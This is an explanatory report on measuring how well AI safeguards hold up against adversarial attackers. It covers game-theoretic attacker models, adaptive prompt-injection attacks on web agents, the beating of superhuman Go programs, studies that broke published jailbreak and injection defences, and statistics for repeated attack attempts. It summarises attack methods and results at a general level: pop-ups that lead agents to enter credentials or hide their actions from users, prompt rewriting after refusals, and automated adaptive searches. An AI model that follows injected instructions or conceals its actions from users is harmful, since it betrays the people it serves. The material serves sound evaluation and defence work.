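The proof requires that at least some good hackers can examine an open system at no cost. Park and Park note that the proof does not carry over directly if examining the system costs everyone even a little. The argument also assumes that reported weaknesses get fixed, and a weakness in a language model may be harder to remove than an ordinary software bug. Their idea of openness includes promising not to sue researchers and paying for reports, so a developer may get some of the benefit without publishing its filters.

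Secrecy can still work for a time. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) compares a hidden defence to a pit covered with leaves, which may catch the first trespasser but not others who have learned where it is. Secrecy therefore works best when attackers can't try again, learn little from an attack or can't tell each other what they learned. Most secrets about AI systems meet these conditions poorly, since attackers can easily try again, the reply shows whether an attack worked, and successful prompts circulate online.

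Swire points out that some defences stay hidden even when attackers run into them. A hidden camera can film an intruder without revealing itself, unlike a pit, which is discovered once someone falls in. An attacker learns much less from a monitor that silently flags an account for later review than from a filter that refuses on the spot. Defenders can also keep changing their defences, so that each attack is like a first attack.

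Some evidence suggests that hiding information slows attackers down. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks spread faster and reached more of the target population after full disclosure of a software flaw than after limited disclosure. But this evidence concerns particular flaws, and an owner can keep a flaw secret until it is fixed while making the design public. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) says that hiding the key to a copy-protection scheme doesn't stop a sophisticated attacker, but that most attackers are not sophisticated. This is a reason to account for secrecy when estimating casual misuse, as long as skilled attackers do not share their methods.

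Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time while a filter's design is secret and 20% once attackers have worked it out, which takes them 20 days. If the developer replaces the filter every 30 days, attackers who arrive at a steady pace succeed on average

$$\frac{20\times 2\% + 10\times 20\%}{30} = 8\%$$

of the time. But a patient attacker can wait for the last ten days and succeed 20% of the time, so the worst-case loss is the same as if there were no secret. A careful evaluator would test the filter both with and without knowledge of its design, and report the 2% only with an estimate of how long it will last.

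### Attackers who do research first

Attackers can also learn things that the defender doesn't know. Brown and Cox give an example in which this changes the best defence, even though the attacker never sees the defender's plan.

An attacker can carry out plan A, which has a 30% chance of working, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or prepare lightly for both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. If the attacker can't learn any more, B is the obvious choice, so the defender should prepare heavily for B. This saves an expected 540,000 lives, compared with 480,000 for preparing lightly for both.

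Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and the attacker then uses it. Otherwise the attacker falls back on A, which works 30% of the time. Preparing heavily for B still saves 540,000 lives, but splitting the effort now saves more:

$$0.6\times 800{,}000 + 0.4\times 0.3\times 800{,}000 = 576{,}000$$

The example also includes an attacker who can research both plans and prefers A if both would work. The table gives the expected deaths in all three cases.

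| Plans the attacker can research | Chance of an attempt | Deaths with no preparation | Deaths with heavy preparation for B | Deaths with light preparation for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| B only | 100% | 720,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both | 72% | 720,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Preparing for the most likely attack is best only if the defender is right about what the attacker knows. Splitting preparation instead leads to 60,000 more deaths if the attacker does no research, but 198,000 fewer if the attacker researches both plans.

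Brown and Cox conclude from the last row that better information for attackers may reduce threats. An attacker who learns that neither plan would work doesn't try, so the chance of an attempt falls from 100% to 72%. That helps if even failed attempts do harm, for example by causing panic. But it doesn't reduce expected deaths, because the attempts the attacker gives up would have failed anyway.

Giving the attacker more information never helps the defender in a zero-sum game, because the attacker could always ignore it. But it can reduce the actual harm when the two sides' aims are not exactly opposed. In the second version of the two-channel game, for example, an attacker who had not seen the plan could do more damage than one who knew it.

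Defenders rarely know how much attackers have found out. Kim and colleagues expect that people who supply feedback for training an AI model could partly learn which samples or contributors the auditors tend to recheck. Adversarial risk analysis handles this uncertainty by assigning a probability to each possible class of attacker. In an example about air marshals, Rios and Rios Insua have the defender assign 80% to attackers who can work out the defender's reasoning and 20% to a class whose reasoning the defender knows much less about. The defender then estimates what each class believes, including about the defender. When the defender has no more information to draw on, it assumes a distribution that expresses ignorance and checks how much the answer depends on it.

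In the zero-sum two-channel game, suppose a share $s$ of attackers can see which channel the reviewer is watching today and the rest know only the probabilities. Watching channel 1 at random two thirds of the time gives an average loss of $3.33 + 3.33s$, while always watching it gives a loss of 5. The random plan is better as long as fewer than half of the attackers can see the reviewer. To choose between these plans, the developer only needs to know whether $s$ is below one half, but reporting the random plan's expected loss requires a more exact estimate.

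### Attackers who choose imperfectly

Even well-informed people don't always make the best choice. Quantal response is a model in which people choose better options more often but not always. If $U_i$ is the attacker's expected payoff from target $i$, the probability of choosing that target is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\lambda U_i}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_k}}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ measures how rational the attacker is. When $\lambda$ is zero, the attacker chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows, the attacker's choice approaches the best response.

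In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) had people recruited online each choose one of eight gates to attack, three of which had guards. The players knew the probability of a guard at each gate and what they would win or lose there. Even so, between 67% and 73% of choices differed from those of a perfectly rational attacker. In six of seven sets of payoffs, plans based on quantal response protected the gates better than plans for a perfectly rational attacker, and there was no significant difference in the seventh.

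A more cautious plan was designed for an attacker who always picks the target worst for the defender. It did significantly worse on average than the quantal response plans in all seven sets, but it generally had the best result against the most damaging player. Evaluators could therefore reasonably choose different plans depending on whether they want to predict average harm or limit the worst harm.

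In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) tested 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit and found that they chose more rationally than online workers, but still far from perfectly. They estimated $\lambda$ at 0.91 for the experts and 0.77 for the online workers. At these values, if one target were worth two points more than another, the experts would choose it about 6.2 times as often, and the online workers about 4.7 times as often.

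It is less clear that defenders should rely on a model of how people choose. Nguyen and colleagues report that a robust method, which limits the defender's loss when attackers stray from their best choice, had earlier beaten plain quantal response even when researchers had ample data to fit the model. They then changed the model so that players weighed the guards, the reward and the penalty separately instead of calculating an expected payoff. Against online workers, the new version significantly beat the robust method in 13 of 22 sets of payoffs and lost in one. Against the experts, it won in six and lost in three.

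An attacker's imperfect choices can hurt the defender. In the second version of the two-channel game, the reviewer watched channel 1 just over a third of the time, which made channel 2 slightly more attractive to the attacker and kept the loss to about 1.67. An attacker who follows quantal response would hardly notice the difference and would use each channel about half the time, for a loss of about 4.17. With $\lambda$ at 0.55, the value Yang and colleagues estimated from one group of players, the reviewer does best by watching channel 1 about 53% of the time, for a loss of about 2.99. This is only an illustration, because $\lambda$ depends on the game and on the units of the payoffs.

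The players in these experiments made quick choices for small sums, while an organised group of real attackers might spend months on one decision. The average skill of attackers also matters little once they can copy the best attack. Quantal response is therefore better for estimating the harm from many independent casual attackers than for estimating a worst-case loss.

### How large a budget to allow

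The worst-case loss is informative only if the attacker's abilities are limited. An attacker without limits could repeat a request until even a very rare failure occurred, steal the weights or bribe the reviewer. The worst-case loss would then equal the full harm for almost any defence, and the game value would also equal the full harm, so the measurement could not distinguish a good design from a bad one.

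Cryptographers have the same problem. Swire notes that an attacker who can try every possible key will eventually read the message, so designers make the number of keys too large for any known computer to search. With a key of 128 binary digits, a machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. Cryptographers call such a cipher secure because they assume the attacker's computing power is limited.

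A budget cap also lets a developer match the protection to the likely attacker. Swire compares this to choosing a front-door lock, where a cheap one may stop a casual intruder but not a professional burglar. A cap can also distinguish between designs that would all fail against an unlimited attacker. If one design breaks after 10 hours of expert work and another after 1,000, only the first fails a test capped at 100 hours.

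The objection to a cap is that it can produce almost any result. With a nine-hour budget, both designs in this example would look perfect. Developers also have a reason to choose a low cap, since it makes their systems look safer and reduces the cost of testing.

Attackers may also have larger budgets than they seem to, because they can cooperate. Five hundred hobbyists who each spend two hours and share what they learn have put in 1,000 hours in total, so a cap based on what one person would spend is too low for such a group.

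Evaluators can address these valid objections to a single hidden cap by measuring the loss at several budgets, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 hours, and reporting every result. Leaving the budget unlimited would not solve the problem. The range should reflect how many hours plausible attackers could put in together. If the loss is still rising at the largest budget evaluators can test, they should report that too.

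### Web agents under three attacker models

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured the same defences under several attacker models. The defences were for web agents, AI systems that use websites on a person's behalf. Browser-use agents get a picture of the page and a list of its buttons and fields, while computer-use agents get only the picture.

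The attacker controlled a pop-up on a page the agent visited, and any page the pop-up led to, but not the user's task or the agent's instructions. An attack succeeded if the agent typed into the attacker's sign-in form, granted a permission or requested a file before the defence intervened. Every attacker knew the website and the user's task but did not have the defence's weights.

| | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Transferred attack |
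|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of how the defence works | None | Full description | Full description, used against another agent |
| Tries on the target agent while preparing | None | Up to 10 per page | None |
| Average success, browser-use agents | 81.4% | 92.0% | 84.1% and 94.7% |
| Average success, computer-use agents | 78.2% | 91.9% | 92.2% and 83.9% |

The averages cover 11 defences for browser-use agents and 10 for computer-use agents. The transferred attacks have two figures because Zhang and colleagues tried them on agents built on two other models, Gemma and Muse.

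Results for individual defences differed widely from the averages. Most defences did little even against the fixed attack, which succeeded about 90% of the time against agents with no defence. Adapting the attack made the most difference against defences that had seemed to work. Against SnapGuard, which looks for signs of an attack in screenshots, the success rate rose from 15.9% to 80.6% for browser-use agents and from 24.3% to 78.3% for computer-use agents.

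The choice of fixed attack can matter just as much. Four of the defences, including SnapGuard, stopped every attack in an older test of browser-use agents, where pop-ups openly stated the attacker's goal. One of the four, WARD-2B, let through 87.0% of the new fixed attacks, and only slightly more, 92.0%, when the attacker could adapt.

The adaptive attackers had both a description of the defence and feedback from up to ten tries, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. On browser-use agents, three of the defences never raised an alarm against the fixed attack, so the attacker had no detection to evade. Adaptation still raised the average success rate against them from 89.3% to about 95%, probably in part by making the pop-ups more persuasive.

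The transferred attacks are evidence against relying on restricted access. The attacker prepared them on a different agent with the same defence, without trying them on the target, yet they succeeded more than 80% of the time in every combination of agent and defence. But Zhang and colleagues transferred only pages that had worked in at least two of three runs, so these rates are not directly comparable with the others.

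Zhang and colleagues point out that none of these figures is an upper limit, because the search stopped after ten tries. They also adapted the attacks on a single small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, so the rates may be quite different for agents built on stronger models.

They also retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages, which reduced the fixed attack's success to zero, much as the developer in the two-channel game can avoid any loss if they know that the attacker will always use channel 1. But the retrained defence raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for computer-use agents and 77% for browser-use agents, compared with 1.1% before retraining.

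## Testing with attackers who adapt

The adaptive attacks on web agents succeeded about 92% of the time, with at most ten tries per page. A longer search might have found better attacks, and the successes already found would still count, so adaptive testing gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

### Why evaluators search instead of calculating

To calculate a worst-case loss exactly, evaluators need to know the loss from every attack that the attacker model allows. The two-channel game had only two attacks. A language model that recognises 100,000 tokens, the words and parts of words it reads, can receive $10^{100}$ different prompts of 20 tokens. According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, one well-known automated attack chooses a string of that length by making 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total. The attack uses earlier results to guide its search, but it isn't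 guaranteed to find the most harmful string.

Let $W_{\text{found}}$ be the expected loss from the best attack that the testers found, and $U$ an upper limit that somebody has proved. Then

$$W_{\text{found}} \;\le\; W(d) \;\le\; U$$

Without a proof, $U$ is the full harm. If a red team's best attack succeeds 5% of the time, the worst-case success rate is between 5% and 100%. If the red team finds nothing, the rate is between 0% and 100%, so the test hasn't narrowed the range. A failed search can be evidence of safety only if evaluators know something about how often the same search succeeds against unsafe systems.

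The lower limit can also be wrong. Testers who try hundreds of attacks and keep the one with the most successes have selected partly for luck, so they should run that attack again on fresh trials before reporting its success rate.

### What formal guarantees cover

Certified robustness is a proof that no change below a stated size to a given input can alter a model's output. For an image classifier, the proof might cover every picture that differs from one photograph by less than a small amount in each pixel. It would not cover an attacker who uses a different photograph, and rewording a request does not count as a small change in this sense. Defences without a proof have done worse. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes a cycle in which each new defence countered one specific attack and the next attack got around it.

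A system's design can also provide a guarantee. Some AI agents decide which steps to take before they read any untrusted text, so an instruction in an email cannot add a step. *The Attacker Moves Second* left out such defences, including CaMeL, because its attacks were certain to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. But it notes that these defences suit a limited set of tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the steps must depend on the email, and the guarantee no longer holds.

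*AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark that searches for new prompt injections against whatever defence is in place. CaMeL and another design, ROPE, resisted these attacks best. Both restrict where the details of an action, such as the recipient of a message, may come from. The paper argues that any defence that works by recognising malicious text is unlikely to win, because the attacker can always rerun the search against the latest version.

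As of 2026, guarantees exist for small changes to particular inputs and for agents whose steps a developer can fix in advance. Neither kind of guarantee limits what a chatbot will write in reply to an arbitrary prompt, so in practice $U$ is still the full harm for jailbreaks.

### The Go programs that lost to weak opponents

Computers have played the board game Go better than any human since the 2010s. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

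The attacker lost to amateur Go players and beat KataGo only by leading it into blunders that a person would avoid. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several top Go programs without a computer's help. Measuring how often KataGo lost to strong human players would have produced a very low failure rate and missed this weakness.

KataGo had learned by playing against itself. In theory, an idealised version of this training leads to an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit, and the self-play methods for language models described earlier rely on the same kind of result. KataGo evidently had not reached such an equilibrium. Wang and colleagues' first attacker tricked it into ending the game too early. When they blocked that trick and repeated the search, they found the second, more powerful attack.

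Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three later defences:

- KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to its training. The new version never lost to the original attacker, but further training brought that attacker's win rate from 0% back up to 92%, using 8% of the computing power spent on the defence.
- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker and the defence took turns to improve. The final version lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing power, won 81%.
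- They also built a Go program on a different type of neural network, in case the original type was to blame. It lost to the same class of attack.

The defences did make attacks harder. The original attack won 72% of games against an undefended KataGo that examined ten million positions per move. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that a newly trained attacker won 65% against the December 2023 version at 4,096 positions per move but only 27% at 65,536. The improvement did not last, because Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker that won 56% against the May 2024 version at 65,536 positions per move.

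Tseng and colleagues consider Go unusually favourable to defenders, since an attacker can only make legal moves and the program is far better than its human opponents. But the Go program has no other safeguards, whereas a company that runs a chatbot can add filters, watch for suspicious accounts and ban them. The Go results are therefore stronger evidence about training than about a complete defence.

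### Twelve defences that had looked safe

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (October 2025), tested twelve published defences meant to protect language models from jailbreaks and prompt injections. The team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Three defences added instructions to the prompt, three trained the model on known attacks, four filtered inputs or outputs, and two relied on a secret check. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

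The researchers adapted the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences. For one model trained to resist prompt injection, the reported success rate of a standard set of static attacks was 2%, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. The most resistant filter let through 71% of attacks. Knowing how a defence worked helped but was not essential. Against one of the secret checks, the attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence and 95% with full knowledge.

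Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the automated search both tried 29 of the scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69% within 800 queries. This comparison favours the people, because many of them worked on each scenario and the search had only one run. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the search did.

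The researchers warn against ranking the defences by these results. They tested each defence on the benchmark its designers had used, and the benchmarks differ in their tasks and definitions of success. Attack success rates of 71% against one defence and 96% against another therefore do not show that the first is better. The search was also less successful on some models. With GPT-5 Mini as the underlying model, it succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the defence. The researchers believe a larger budget would raise these rates, but they did not test this.

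The static attack on GPT-5 Mini failed every time, both with each of the seven defences tried and with no defence, so it could not show whether any of the defences had an effect. The undefended model was still vulnerable to the adaptive search, which succeeded 75% of the time.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, an agent completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a defence but only 39% with the most resistant filter. A filter that blocks enough harmless text will also block some attacks, and the researchers question whether the filters would keep their modest advantage at an acceptable rate of false alarms. They still consider filters useful against unskilled attackers.

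### Attacks written for one model

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured what testers gain by writing new attacks for a particular model. Agent hijacking is prompt injection against an AI agent. The agents tested ran on an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than the previous version. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time.

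CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random selection of tasks from a simulated office. They tested the attacks on other tasks from the same office to check that they didn't work only on the tasks used to develop them. The best attack succeeded 81% of the time on these held-back tasks. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging environments. The model is now old, so 81% is not an estimate of how vulnerable agents are today. But testers who had only repeated the old attacks would have reported a large improvement and missed most of the remaining risk.

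*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and broke every model. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep it from telling the user. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

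The rate per attempt combines the work of beginners and experts, and a few skilled people influenced it disproportionately, so it is a poor guide to what the best attacker can do. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants saw more of the agent's conversation than real attackers usually would. The rates may be an upper bound on how often such attempts would work in practice, but that does not make them an upper bound on the worst-case loss, since the participants may have missed the best attacks.

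Successful attacks also transferred unequally between models. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models in the contest, but none of the sampled attacks that had broken the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Testing a strong model with prompts that beat weak ones can therefore make it look almost perfect. Testers with little time would do better to start with attacks that have beaten the most resistant system they can find.

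### What a low-effort attacker achieves

Many attackers have neither the skill nor the patience for this kind of work. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested what such people could achieve against leading models in June and July 2026. The FAR.AI team gathered 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The team used only static attacks, excluding any that adjust to the target's responses.

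The attacks were attempts to get help in five fields: cyberattacks, chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, and explosive weapons. The team called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of these fields.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
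|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 58 dollars |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 278 dollars |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The results for Grok and Gemini are enough to show that those models are vulnerable, since an attacker needs only one method that works. The zeros are harder to interpret. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in any one field would cost at least $14,200, if one exists. This figure applies to an attacker who draws at random from the same techniques. By the rule of three, no successes in 1,000 random draws means that fewer than about 0.3% of the combinations work. There are more than 100 million combinations, so some 300,000 might still work.

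The cost also depends on the attacker's skill. Against Gemini, 1.8% of the random attacks and 46% of the expert's were universal jailbreaks, so an expert might break one of the more resistant models for much less than the estimate. Timm and colleagues note that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most resistant models but cost substantially more to run. They say that passing their test does not show that a model is secure.

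Their judge, a set of three automated checks, missed 23.6% of the real successes in a sample of 600 human-labelled responses. All the real successes in the sample came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and an older version of Grok, so the judge's miss rate is unknown for the models where it found the fewest successes.

Adaptive attacks on one of the resistant models produced a different result. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports on automated attacks that pursued 7,826 harmful aims. Claude Fable 5 gave 620 harmful answers that at least four of five judge models confirmed. Across the three models in the study, almost all the confirmed successes came from attacks that rewrote the prompt after a refusal. The two results are compatible because the second study covered a wider range of harms and counted single answers instead of methods that work across a whole field.

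*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that people and algorithms can still consistently get around the safeguards of leading models, but that developers have greatly increased the effort this takes. For many decisions, the useful result of a red-team test is therefore how much effort the first successful attack took.

### What a failed attack is worth

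A failed attack is evidence of safety only to the extent that the same attack would have succeeded against an unsafe system. Kaur turns this into a number. Let $q_1$ be the probability that a red-team campaign succeeds against a system whose risk is unacceptable, and $q_0$ the probability that it succeeds against one whose risk is acceptable. A campaign that fails then provides

$$\kappa = \left|\log_2 \frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|$$

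bits of evidence. When $q_1$ is larger than $q_0$, each bit halves the odds that the system is unsafe. The table shows the effect on someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely before the campaign. The success rates are illustrations, not measurements.

| Success against unsafe systems | Success against safe systems | Evidence from a failed campaign | Probability that the system is unsafe afterwards |
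|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 0.58 bits | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 0 bits | 50% |
| 99% | 90% | 3.32 bits | 9% |

The campaign in the top row fails against 10% of unsafe systems and 90% of safe ones, so a failure is nine times as likely if the system is safe. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide equally strong evidence that the failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. A campaign that succeeds equally often against both kinds of system provides no evidence when it fails, however high its success rate.

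In the last row, the campaign breaks 99% of unsafe systems and 90% of safe ones. Its failures are rare, but they help tell safe systems from unsafe ones because they are ten times as likely with a safe system. In practice, it would be hard to establish that the rates were 99% and 90% rather than, say, 95% for both.

A successful attack sets a lower limit on the worst-case loss without any of this arithmetic, because it shows directly that an attacker can cause the harm.

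This calculation counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 prompts, each based on the reply to the last. For a second trial, somebody else has to start again without knowing what the first person tried. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by counting each prompt as a trial.

To estimate $q_1$, evaluators run the same campaign on a positive control, a system they already know to be unsafe, and see whether they succeed. Kaur reports that developers often build such systems but almost never publish the results. Testing only a few controls also leaves the estimate uncertain. If a red team breaks nine of ten unsafe systems, the 95% interval for $q_1$ runs from about 56% to 99.7%. With $q_0$ at 10%, a failed campaign could then provide anywhere from 1 to about 8 bits of evidence. Estimating $q_0$ is even harder, because evaluators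 would need systems they already know to be acceptably safe. And if the system under test detects that the campaign is a test but the control does not, the control will make the campaign look more informative than it is.

### Judging whether a red team tried hard enough

The best sign that attackers made a serious effort is that the same people broke something comparable with the same tools and budget. Most developers can easily provide an undefended copy of the system as a control, which would have immediately shown that the static test on GPT-5 Mini was inadequate. An undefended copy is easy to break, however, so a version with a known but well-hidden weakness makes a better control.

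Time matters too. Of the three outside firms that tested Claude Opus 5, only the one that spent roughly 100 hours completed a task.

A reader of a red-team report should also check whether the testers wrote attacks for this particular defence, knowing its design. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of every defence in the system. If the testers just ran a public collection of prompts, their result applies only to attackers who do the same.

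Evaluators sometimes stop when further attempts bring no new successes. But a plateau shows only that one method has stopped finding new weaknesses, so testers should try another before concluding that the system has no more. Nasr and colleagues' automated search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, yet people succeeded in scenarios where it had failed. If successes are still coming in at a steady pace, as they were for every model in Dziemian and colleagues' contest, the search is clearly unfinished. The contest's count of successes is imperfect, though, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates, and many of the later successes may have been variations on earlier ones.

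People should also read the outputs, because automated attackers can learn to fool the judge instead of the system, which inflates the success rate. Nasr and colleagues saw this happen and checked their successes by hand. In the FAR.AI tests, most of the judge's mistakes were harmful outputs that it passed as harmless, so testers who report no successes should have people check a sample of the outputs the judge passed.

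If two teams search for weaknesses independently, a developer can roughly estimate how many both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. Suppose each team finds ten weaknesses and only two are the same. The second team has found a fifth of the first team's weaknesses, which suggests that it found about a fifth of all weaknesses. The total would then be around 50, of which the teams have found 18. If nine of the ten were the same, the total would be about 11, and the teams would have found nearly all of them. But both teams will tend to find the easier weaknesses, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

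## Accounting for repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. To estimate what an attacker can achieve, an evaluator has to convert the success rate per attempt into the chance of at least one success in as many attempts as the attacker can make.

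### From one try to many

Suppose an attack on one goal succeeds with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent. All $k$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A 1% chance per try becomes 63% after 100 tries and 99% after 500.

Most tests cover many goals, and some goals are easier to reach than others. Let $\theta$ be the chance of success per try, which varies from goal to goal. The attack success rate after $k$ tries is then an average over the goals:

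$$S_k = \mathbb{E}\,[\,1-(1-\theta)^k\,]$$

The rate for one try, $S_1$, is the average of $\theta$, but that average does not determine the rate for more tries. If every goal has a 9.1% chance per try, 100 tries succeed on 99.99% of the goals. If 9.1% of the goals always succeed and the rest never do, 100 tries still succeed on only 9.1%. Any other mix of goals with the same average falls between these two extremes:

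$$S_1 \;\le\; S_k \;\le\; 1-(1-S_1)^k$$

A reader who knows only the rate for one try can use these limits, but they are often too far apart to be useful.

The average is enough for a developer who wants to know the total number of harmful answers. With 100 goals and 100 tries at each, the expected total is about 909 in both cases. To know how many different goals an attacker can reach, the developer also needs to know how the chance of a harmful answer varies between goals.

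An attacker who would accept any of the goals can do better by switching between them. If the attacker picks a goal at random for each try, each try has a 9.1% chance of success however much the goals differ, and the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 61%. If only 9.1% of the goals can succeed, an attacker who picks one at random and keeps trying it still has a 9.1% chance of success after ten tries.

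### The beta model

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the differences between goals with a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, set its shape:

$$f(\theta) = \frac{\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

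Here $B(\alpha,\beta)$ is the constant that makes the total probability 1, and the average of $\theta$ is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. When $\alpha$ is below 1 and $\beta$ is above 1, most goals have a small chance of success and a few have a much larger one.

A goal with success probability $\theta$ survives $k$ tries with probability $(1-\theta)^k$. Multiplying the curve by this term only adds $k$ to the exponent of $(1-\theta)$, so the average over all goals is a ratio of two such constants:

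$$1-S_k = \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}\times\frac{\beta+1}{\alpha+\beta+1}\times\dots\times\frac{\beta+k-1}{\alpha+\beta+k-1}$$

Each fraction in the product is the chance that the next try fails on a goal where every earlier try has failed. With $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=4$, the first try fails with probability 4/4.4, or 90.9%, and the next with probability 5/5.4, or 92.6%. The chance of success on the next try falls from 9.1% at the start to 2.8% after ten failures and 0.4% after 100, because the goals that remain are the harder ones, although the difficulty of each goal stays the same.

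| Tries per goal | Every goal has a 9.1% chance | Beta distribution with parameters 0.4 and 4 | 9.1% of goals always succeed, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 61.4% | 40.7% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 73.6% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 89.4% | 9.1% |

For large $k$, the product is close to a simple power of $k$:

$$1-S_k \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}$$

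where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. In the example, the right-hand side is $1.69\,k^{-0.4}$, so the share of goals that remain unbroken falls by a factor of about 2.5 with each tenfold increase in tries. A larger $\alpha$ makes it fall faster. Feng and colleagues describe the effect of $\alpha$ the other way round in one passage, but their formula and proof are clear on this point.

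### Forecasting from a small test

The model lets an evaluator forecast the success rate for more tries than the test included.

1. Make $n$ tries at each goal and count the successes.
2. Find the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those counts most likely.
3. Start from the measured rate after $n$ tries and extend it to $N$ tries:

$$S_N \approx 1-(1-S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If a test finds a success rate of 73.6% after 100 tries and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 89.5%.

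A simpler method puts each goal's observed success rate into the formula for repeated tries. Its forecast is too low because it treats a goal with no observed successes as impossible. If each try has a 0.5% chance of success, there is a 61% chance that 100 tries all fail, but less than a 1% chance that 1,000 do.

Feng and colleagues compared the two methods on 159 harmful requests, using three jailbreak methods, two models and two judges. They tried each request 10,000 times in each of the 12 combinations to find the true rates. With 100 tries per request, the beta model's forecasts for 1,000 tries were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method.

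Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, so developers should expect the method to understate the risk slightly. The worst forecast was 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. The beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine combinations, and the worst forecast came from one of the other three. The models tested, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, were much easier to break than today's leading models.

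Forecasts for very large numbers of tries depend on the goals that almost never succeed, and a small test provides the least information about those goals. The beta model assumes that every goal succeeds eventually. If a filter made a fifth of the goals impossible, and the rest followed the example above, the success rate would level off at 80%. An evaluator who tries each goal 100 times can't reliably tell an impossible goal from one that succeeds once in 10,000 tries. Feng and colleagues describe a version of the model that includes a share of impossible goals, but the evaluator then has to estimate that share as well.

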